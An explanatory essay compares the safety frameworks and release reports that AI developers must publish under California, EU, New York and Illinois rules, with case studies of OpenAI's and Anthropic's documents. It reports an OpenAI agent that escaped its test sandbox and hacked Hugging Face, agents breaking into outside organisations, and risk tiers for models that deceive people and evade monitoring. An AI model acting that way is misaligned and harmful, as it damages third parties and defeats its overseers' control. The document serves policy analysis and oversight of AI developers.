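# Does writing one safety report for several laws turn it into boilerplate?

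## The safety documents AI companies must publish, and who they are for

In a frontier AI safety report, the developer of one of the most capable current AI models describes the severe harms the model could contribute to, the tests it ran for them, and the precautions it took. Companies wrote these reports voluntarily until August 2025. Since then the European Union and California have made them compulsory. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's main duties start a year after that. Developers usually release the same model in all these places at once, so it is easiest to write one text and use it everywhere. The worry about this reuse across jurisdictions is that a text written to suit every authority may end up uninformative to all its readers.

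### Three kinds of document

A safety framework sets out in advance which model abilities a company thinks would pose severe risks, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December.

A model card is released with a specific model and describes its uses, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2019 as a page or two of plain facts. The long versions, called system cards, can now run to hundreds of pages.

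The release report, the newest of these documents, exists because of legislation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish one, which it calls a "transparency report", whenever they release a new frontier model. The EU's Code of Practice has a counterpart, the model report, which goes to the regulator.

Business customers read these documents to learn whether a model suits a particular task. Outside researchers want test results they can compare. Regulators want to know whether the company did what the law requires, and a state attorney general may want to check the company's promises against its conduct. Competitors read the documents too, and people looking for weaknesses to attack presumably do as well.

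### What the four sets of rules require

Most of SB 53's paperwork comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally. Each new model also requires a published release report. Seven of the items in that report are facts such as the release date and supported languages, which a reader could find on the product page. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the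 results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance some other way. Signatories send their framework and model reports in full to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The main reader is therefore the regulator, rather than the public as in California.

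New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53, but amendments brought it closer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act is close to SB 53 with a few words changed, though one change could matter a good deal. In California the framework "describes how" a company approaches the ten topics, whereas the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the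 company handles them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same ten topics and also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The clause on release reports has no start date of its own, but the law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, took it to start in 2028 as well.

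| | SB 53 (California) | Code of Practice (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signatories have followed it since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Documents | Framework; release report; summaries of risks from internal use | Framework; model report | As California, but the framework "in detail" | As California, plus a yearly outside audit |
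| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | As California | As California |
| Who sees them | Public; internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | AI Office in full; public in summary, where necessary | Public; internal-use summaries go to an office in the financial regulator | Public, including the redacted audit; internal-use summaries go to the emergency agency |
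| Deadlines | Release report by the release; changed framework within 30 days; incidents within 15 days | Model report by the release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | As California, but incidents within 72 hours | As New York; audit report online within 30 days of receipt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (Senate-passed text) |

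The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of risks is broader, and its threshold for training computation is a tenth of theirs.

California's rules on penalties, false statements and redactions determine what a careful lawyer will let a company write. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, and Kodama and Chen point out that breaking its own framework counts as one. The state sets the topics the framework must cover, but the company writes the commitments it must then keep. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were reasonable and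 made in good faith are exempt.

Companies may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Because these duties apply only to redactions, a company that writes vaguely in the first place doesn't have to explain what it left out.

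Enforcement has begun gently in Europe. The European Commission can now request information, demand access to models, issue fines and take a model off the market, but it still describes technical talks with companies as "a first tool of choice". The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

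In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked the two companies for information that a standing document cannot provide: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards.

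California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes part of the complaint as being about deceptive safety claims. Whichever statutes decide the case, lawyers at other developers will probably reread their own safety claims.

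### How the laws encourage reuse

Published comparisons of the rules find overlap like that in the table. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the EU Code, the safety commitments that leading AI companies made for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine have the developer write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and reduce them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the think tank AEI, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template".

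Much of that template came from the companies. New York's legislature wrote in the act that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", and that the act aimed to make those frameworks consistent and sufficient. CSIS likewise concludes that the bills that became law mirror what industry was doing, while heavier ones failed, such as California's SB 1047 with its power to shut models down. So a company subject to SB 53 in January 2026 could often start from a document it already had. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in different ways.

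The laws also contain a clause that lets companies reuse a report with almost no extra work. In California, a developer that puts the required information in "a larger document, including a system card or model card" has complied. New York and Illinois copied the clause almost word for word. One model card can therefore serve as the release report in all three states, and the clause doesn't require the company to mark which passages meet which requirement.

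Some state laws also accept compliance with federal rules, within limits. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has the same provision, also only for incident reports. Illinois's provision covers the whole act, so a developer can count as complying to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard, which must include outside audits. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have let developers satisfy its publication duties by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements instead.

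The laws differ on whether they require outside audits. According to CSIS, California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped its requirement too. Both states instead require developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois kept the audit requirement and also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, a small step towards making companies' reports comparable.

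### Boilerplate and informational value

Here are two sentences of the kind that a release report might contain (both invented):

> We evaluate our most capable models for severe risks before release and apply safeguards appropriate to the results.

> In March an outside laboratory spent four weeks with a version of the model that had no safeguards. The model completed 7 of the 12 steps in our virus-engineering test. Our limit is 5, so we delayed the release until a new filter was in place.

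The first sentence is boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would read the same whatever the facts about the company or model were, so any developer could sign it. The second has high informational value, which is how much a reader learns from a text, judged by how different it would be if the facts were different. Only one developer could sign it, and only about one model. If the model had completed two steps instead of seven, only the second sentence would have to change.

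Length and style are poor guides to how informative a statement is. "No outside evaluator tested this model" is short and dull but informative, because a company that had hired evaluators could not truthfully write it. Specificity, meaning the naming of particular amounts, dates, tests and people, is a decent proxy, but precise figures about last year's model have no informational value for this year's.

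Reusing a passage across jurisdictions therefore doesn't by itself make it boilerplate. A company can send the virus sentence to both Sacramento and Brussels without making it less informative, because the facts are the same in both places. A passage becomes boilerplate when a company reuses it for a new model although the facts have changed, or makes it vaguer so that it can be reused.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it, which it can't do if the documents are boilerplate. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

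### What reuse might do to the text

Because the laws differ, a company might write its public text to the least demanding of them, California's "describes how" standard, and leave out anything that only another authority requires. A single document for every authority would have to satisfy the strictest law, so this works only if the company can put the remainder somewhere else. In Europe it can, because the AI Office receives the full reports in private. The opposite prediction is that the strictest law raises the standard of the shared text, since writing two versions costs money and invites awkward questions about the differences. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named a similar pattern the Brussels effect in 2012. One clue to which prediction is right is whether a document that Californians can read covers harmful manipulation, which is on the EU's list but not California's. Another is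 whether companies add detail once New York's law takes effect.

Making a document legally binding can lead cautious companies to write it more vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to visibly break than one qualified by "as appropriate". In California, each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so the fine alone shouldn't worry companies much. The lawsuits, and European fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, might. If caution is making the documents emptier, their wording should get vaguer when they go from voluntary to legally required, while the companies' practices stay the same.

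Details that help a regulator judge a safeguard may also help an attacker get around it, so a company that writes one report for both regulators and the public will tend to leave those details out. Writing a separate version for regulators avoids this problem, but the public then sees the less detailed one.

However, reuse saves money. A team that doesn't have to draft four frameworks could spend more time running tests and reporting them properly, though nothing requires it to. Shared headings also let readers compare two companies' answers to the same question, and an empty answer looks worse next to a full one. This only works if the companies fill in the headings with their own facts.

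The last danger is that a clause slowly loses its meaning through rote copying. In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott call such a clause a contractual black hole. They studied one that lawyers had copied for decades into government bonds. It promised that the debt would rank equally with the government's other debts, but by the end few people in the business could explain what that required a government to do. Small variations had also appeared in the wording, for reasons no one could recover. Then, in 2012, American courts ruled that the clause barred Argentina from paying creditors who had accepted a settlement while paying nothing to those who had refused.

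A safety framework seems vulnerable to the same process, since it too is a set of promises that lawyers carry over from version to version and that a court may one day have to read. A release report is less vulnerable because each new model brings new results that someone has to add. A sign of boilerplate is a passage that stays the same across several models, or changes in ways that don't reflect anything the company did.

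## OpenAI: one framework for California and the European Union

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document of about 20 pages. It is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI sends to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice. Lawyers, including those at the firm Steptoe, had been advising companies to consider the Californian and European acts together.

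OpenAI describes the document as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The company already had a voluntary policy on severe risks, the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The Preparedness Framework can go further than the law, use its own definition of catastrophic risk, and cover models below the laws' computing thresholds.

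How much someone who reads only the legal version learns about OpenAI varies a great deal from paragraph to paragraph.

### Where the wording comes from

SB 53 deals with "catastrophic" risk and EU law with "systemic" risk. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both and defines it as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Those thresholds come from California's law. The definition leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts, although the word "including" probably keeps it broad enough.

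OpenAI takes its four categories of risk from the EU's Code: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It repeats the Code's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN almost word for word. Its one-sentence definition of loss of control combines European language about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" with Californian language about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

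OpenAI's framework for California and the European Union takes its levels of danger, and much of its text on how OpenAI tests models, from the Preparedness Framework, with slight changes for a European audience. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it took feedback from "the U.S. government and its partners", and the list now includes the European Commission. OpenAI also removed the word "US" from a promise to consult "US national security stakeholders" about nuclear risks.

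OpenAI uses one framework for California and the European Union, but it makes two commitments under EU rules that it doesn't match for California. It promises to update a model's report if something, such as a serious incident, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It also promises to draw up a corrective plan when it finds that it has departed from its commitments, but only for commitments under the Code.

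### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI includes harmful manipulation, the category that only the EU lists, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for instance through influence operations and election interference. OpenAI provides a table of three tiers, from least to most dangerous, for each of the other three categories, but only one short paragraph for manipulation. That paragraph mentions "this risk tier", although OpenAI defines no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

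The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned models a risk level for persuasion. The highest level, which the AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was for a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which was death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses of its models in its terms of service and watch for violations. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He also consulted OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject of research.

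So when OpenAI needed the manipulation category again for the Code, it had no current measure for it. OpenAI says so openly, and its paragraph is somewhat informative, since a company with a working test for manipulation could not have written it. The full version for the AI Office may contain more. Californians got a definition and an admission that the assessment is at an early stage, which is more than SB 53 requires but much less than OpenAI gives for the other three risks.

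### Which paragraphs are informative

The tier descriptions are the most informative part of the governance framework. For example, a model reaches CBRN Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An outside scientist could design an experiment to test a model against the Tier 2 description and publicly disagree with OpenAI about the result.

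In its passage on nuclear weapons, OpenAI writes that it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Tiers 2 and 3 accordingly cover only biological and chemical threats. This tells readers that OpenAI's "CBRN" work is mostly about those two threats, which the heading doesn't show. OpenAI copied most of the explanation from the Preparedness Framework. The copied explanation still applied, because the obstacles to studying nuclear weapons were the same in 2026 as in 2025. But OpenAI left out the framework's sentence saying that it builds its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and measures how well they do so.

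Some routine statements can also turn out true or false. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the company responsible in the EU, and it promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, which is also SB 53's deadline. It lists the officials who may propose changes, including the Head of Preparedness. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If OpenAI ever eliminates the Head of Preparedness position, anyone who checks the list against the company's current roles will be able to tell that the framework is out of date.

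Other paragraphs could appear in any developer's framework. The whole section on outside experts is three sentences, and each uses "may": OpenAI may ask experts for input, the input may include independent testing, and OpenAI may also rely on research it commissions. The section would read the same whether the company had hired twenty outside evaluators that year or none. OpenAI was already cautious in the Preparedness Framework, but there it wrote that it "will" work with outside testers if it judged that a release needed deeper testing and suitable testers were available. This is a small example of wording becoming vaguer in a legal document.

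In the section on safeguards, OpenAI similarly says it applies "appropriate safety mitigations" to bring risks down to "acceptable levels", without defining those levels. When an incident is reportable, OpenAI says it will report it to the "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines", which amounts to a promise to obey the law.

The security section falls in between. OpenAI cites certifications that an outsider could check, such as ISO 27001, a common standard for information security, but many technology companies have those. It also promises incident response "27/7/365", an apparent typo for "24/7/365", so perhaps nobody read that line closely before publication. The section also says "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in a sealed-off computing environment with outgoing connections restricted by default. Less than two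 months later, the agent that hacked Hugging Face got out of its test environment. In August, the company described new measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), including stronger sandboxes and tighter isolation from the internet. The sentence about sandboxes fits OpenAI's practice equally well before and after the incident, so it could not have told a reader how strong the sandboxes were.

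### Cybersecurity in the two frameworks

For cyber capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and its governance framework has three tiers.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | None | Tier 1: help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known attack methods |
| Middle level | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Tier 2: the same, but as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", with examples |
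| Top level | Critical: without human help, finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits; or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Tier 3: the same, almost word for word, with examples |
| Consequence at the middle level | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | None specific to the tier |
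| Consequence at the top level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None specific to the tier |
| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |

The governance framework's largest omission is what OpenAI has to do at each level. The Preparedness Framework sets out those obligations, and an appendix lists kinds of evidence that could show that a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The governance framework repeats "sufficiently minimize" but leaves out the requirements. OpenAI says there only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it omits the commitment to halt development.

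The governance framework makes one omission that favours the public. It leaves out the Preparedness Framework clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use that clause, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

The new material is in the examples under Tier 2, which draw on three skills that OpenAI had found in past cyberattacks that did severe harm: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Readers of the governance framework learn a little more about how the company recognises the middle level.

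The threshold for severe harm is also far lower, as California's law requires, yet the descriptions of the dangerous abilities barely changed. A model would presumably need less ability to contribute to 50 deaths than to thousands, so it seems more likely that OpenAI kept the wording it had than that it judged the same abilities to matter at both scales. The same abilities might matter at both, since a model that can automate attacks on well-defended systems could do moderate or enormous damage, but OpenAI doesn't give that explanation.

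Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The new tiers for loss of control contain no such figure and don't mention AI research. They do grade a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring, for which the Preparedness Framework has no levels. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

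### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One of the safeguards missing from the new framework is the cyber row's requirement for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, when OpenAI uses a High model on a large scale inside the company. That requirement had already caused trouble.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitors checked activity only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report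 on internal use, the document in which it justifies its precautions under its Preparedness Framework.

In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

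The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking commitments that SB 53 had made legally binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

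In the cyber row of the Preparedness Framework, the "in conjunction with" condition appears in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the safeguards. OpenAI's reading has some support, because it is natural to think that a safeguard applies to the risk described beside it. But an appendix gives lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI could make to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On that view, OpenAI has to demonstrate a model's limited autonomy in the report, and can't use it as a reason not to write one. The company could hardly have demonstrated it, because it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

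The same system card contains evidence to the contrary. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also took cyber to be the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. The critics' reading seems better, though it would take a court to settle the matter. Gallagher points out on behalf of the Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

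The legal argument depends on which document counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named one publicly before 28 May. Midas and Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding text, and OpenAI defended itself by interpreting that text, without suggesting that it was the wrong one. So it was probably the Preparedness Framework, but this is an inference.

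Since May the governance framework has been the document that counts, and it doesn't contain the disputed requirement. Someone who brought the same complaint about a new model couldn't cite that requirement from the framework. They might argue that the older policy still counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply to claims about either document. OpenAI's stated reason for writing the new framework was emerging legal requirements, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin two months later, so the change isn't evidence that the dispute prompted it.

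After the Hugging Face hack in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for all its most capable models, and estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

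In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. By then OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and limited Astra's training to environments that met stricter security rules. A reader of only the governance framework could have matched Astra's abilities to Tier 3, but would have found nothing there about stopping or slowing development.

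In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework for documenting why a training run is safe before continuing it. In August it had promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to include its new safeguards, in an announcement that did not mention the governance framework.

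## Anthropic: one framework for the law and another for its own policy

Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law five months before OpenAI did. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet set out how it would comply. Because Anthropic named its binding document in advance, it avoided the kind of confusion OpenAI faced in the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex over which text was binding.

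According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It has tiers for rating what a model can do in each area, and explains how the company reduces the risks, protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents. The announcement names only SB 53 but says the framework will also serve for "other regulatory requirements", so Anthropic meant to reuse it. The announcement's list of risks doesn't include harmful manipulation, the EU category that OpenAI put in its public framework.

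Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, although the company had seemed to be moving towards using it to comply with the law as well. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the policy as an example of the practices the bill would make compulsory. When it agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice, it wrote that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" the policy.

### How the voluntary policy changed

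Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when the compliance framework appeared. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that would keep the risks acceptable. A model that reached a given capability threshold needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). However, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

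Anthropic removed the promise to stop from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Protection against theft of model weights by powerful states is now only a recommendation.

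Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They came round to it because they would rather a company admitted its limits than left a promise in its policy that it wouldn't honour.

The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations, and added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The legal document therefore covers some risks that the voluntary one no longer does.

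In December Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' existing transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it gave up its best-known safety promise, openly and with a long explanation. SB 53's rules on changing a framework didn't apply, because the promise was in the voluntary document. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version within 30 days.

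### Biological weapons in the two documents

Biological weapons are a good test of how the documents differ, because some of Anthropic's most concrete safeguards concern them. In its May 2025 report on introducing its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described the threshold that applied under version 2.2.

| | Voluntary policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Compliance framework (December 2025) | Voluntary policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
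|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | CBRN | CBRN | Chemical and biological |
| First threshold | Model significantly helps people with basic science training to get or use such weapons | Tiers of capability | Much the same, for weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Safeguards at that threshold | ASL-3 | None that bind the company, according to Gallagher | At least as strong as ASL-3: classifiers, access controls, bug bounties, security controls |
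| If the safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment | None that bind the company, on the same account | No firm duty to pause, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| Fine for breaking a commitment | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California | None |

Classifiers here are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

The voluntary policy has a second threshold, for new kinds of weapon, that is unusually precise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at the point where a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. According to the notes, there might be hundreds of such specialists, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Under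 version 3.0, a model could meet the threshold by giving less help, but the weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic changed the threshold in May, and anyone can ask whether a given model meets one wording and not the other.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. Gallagher says the framework, which is binding, is vague and leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, while the detailed commitments are in the policy, which isn't binding. Anthropic's statement that the framework "explains our approach to mitigations" is compatible with this. Under SB 53, a company must describe how it approaches safeguards, which it can do without saying which safeguard it will apply at which tier.

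### What an audit would prove

An auditor compares what a company did with what it wrote, so if the company wrote that it applies appropriate safeguards, almost any conduct will pass. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because the framework "was designed to be easy to pass". Gallagher has only thin evidence of intent, namely the timing and the contrast between the two documents. But the argument doesn't depend on intent, because a vague text is easy to comply with whether or not anyone planned it that way.

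This will matter in Illinois, where yearly audits begin in 2028. If a framework names no safeguards, the public will learn little about them from a clean audit. Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as an independent board overseen by the securities regulator does for American accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better because it doesn't prescribe standards, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to keep up. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't want companies to write them either.

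Another option would be to audit companies against their voluntary policies. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. That reviewer doesn't look at "substantive outcomes", so it might confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without checking whether the report was accurate.

### Why a company might want two documents

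Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. It wants the voluntary policy to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law, and to focus on the dangers it considers gravest. The documents also use "catastrophic" differently. In the voluntary policy, it means something like a threat to human existence or to the stability of global systems, which is far worse than the harm needed to meet SB 53's definition.

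Fines are another argument for keeping the two documents separate, though Anthropic doesn't mention them. If a company had only one document and could be fined for not following it, it might leave out its more ambitious plans. Anthropic's voluntary policy includes material that no law requires, such as a public roadmap of safety goals on which the company grades itself. In April 2026 Anthropic reported meeting two of those goals.

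However, Anthropic has also retreated from precise promises when no fine was at stake. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests couldn't establish the safety margin it had promised. It lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests were worse tests and it had no way to predict the margin confidently. But the new wording was also harder to break, and Anthropic adopted it before either California or the EU had made such documents compulsory, so legal liability can't be the only thing that makes safety promises vaguer.

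Firm promises may also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

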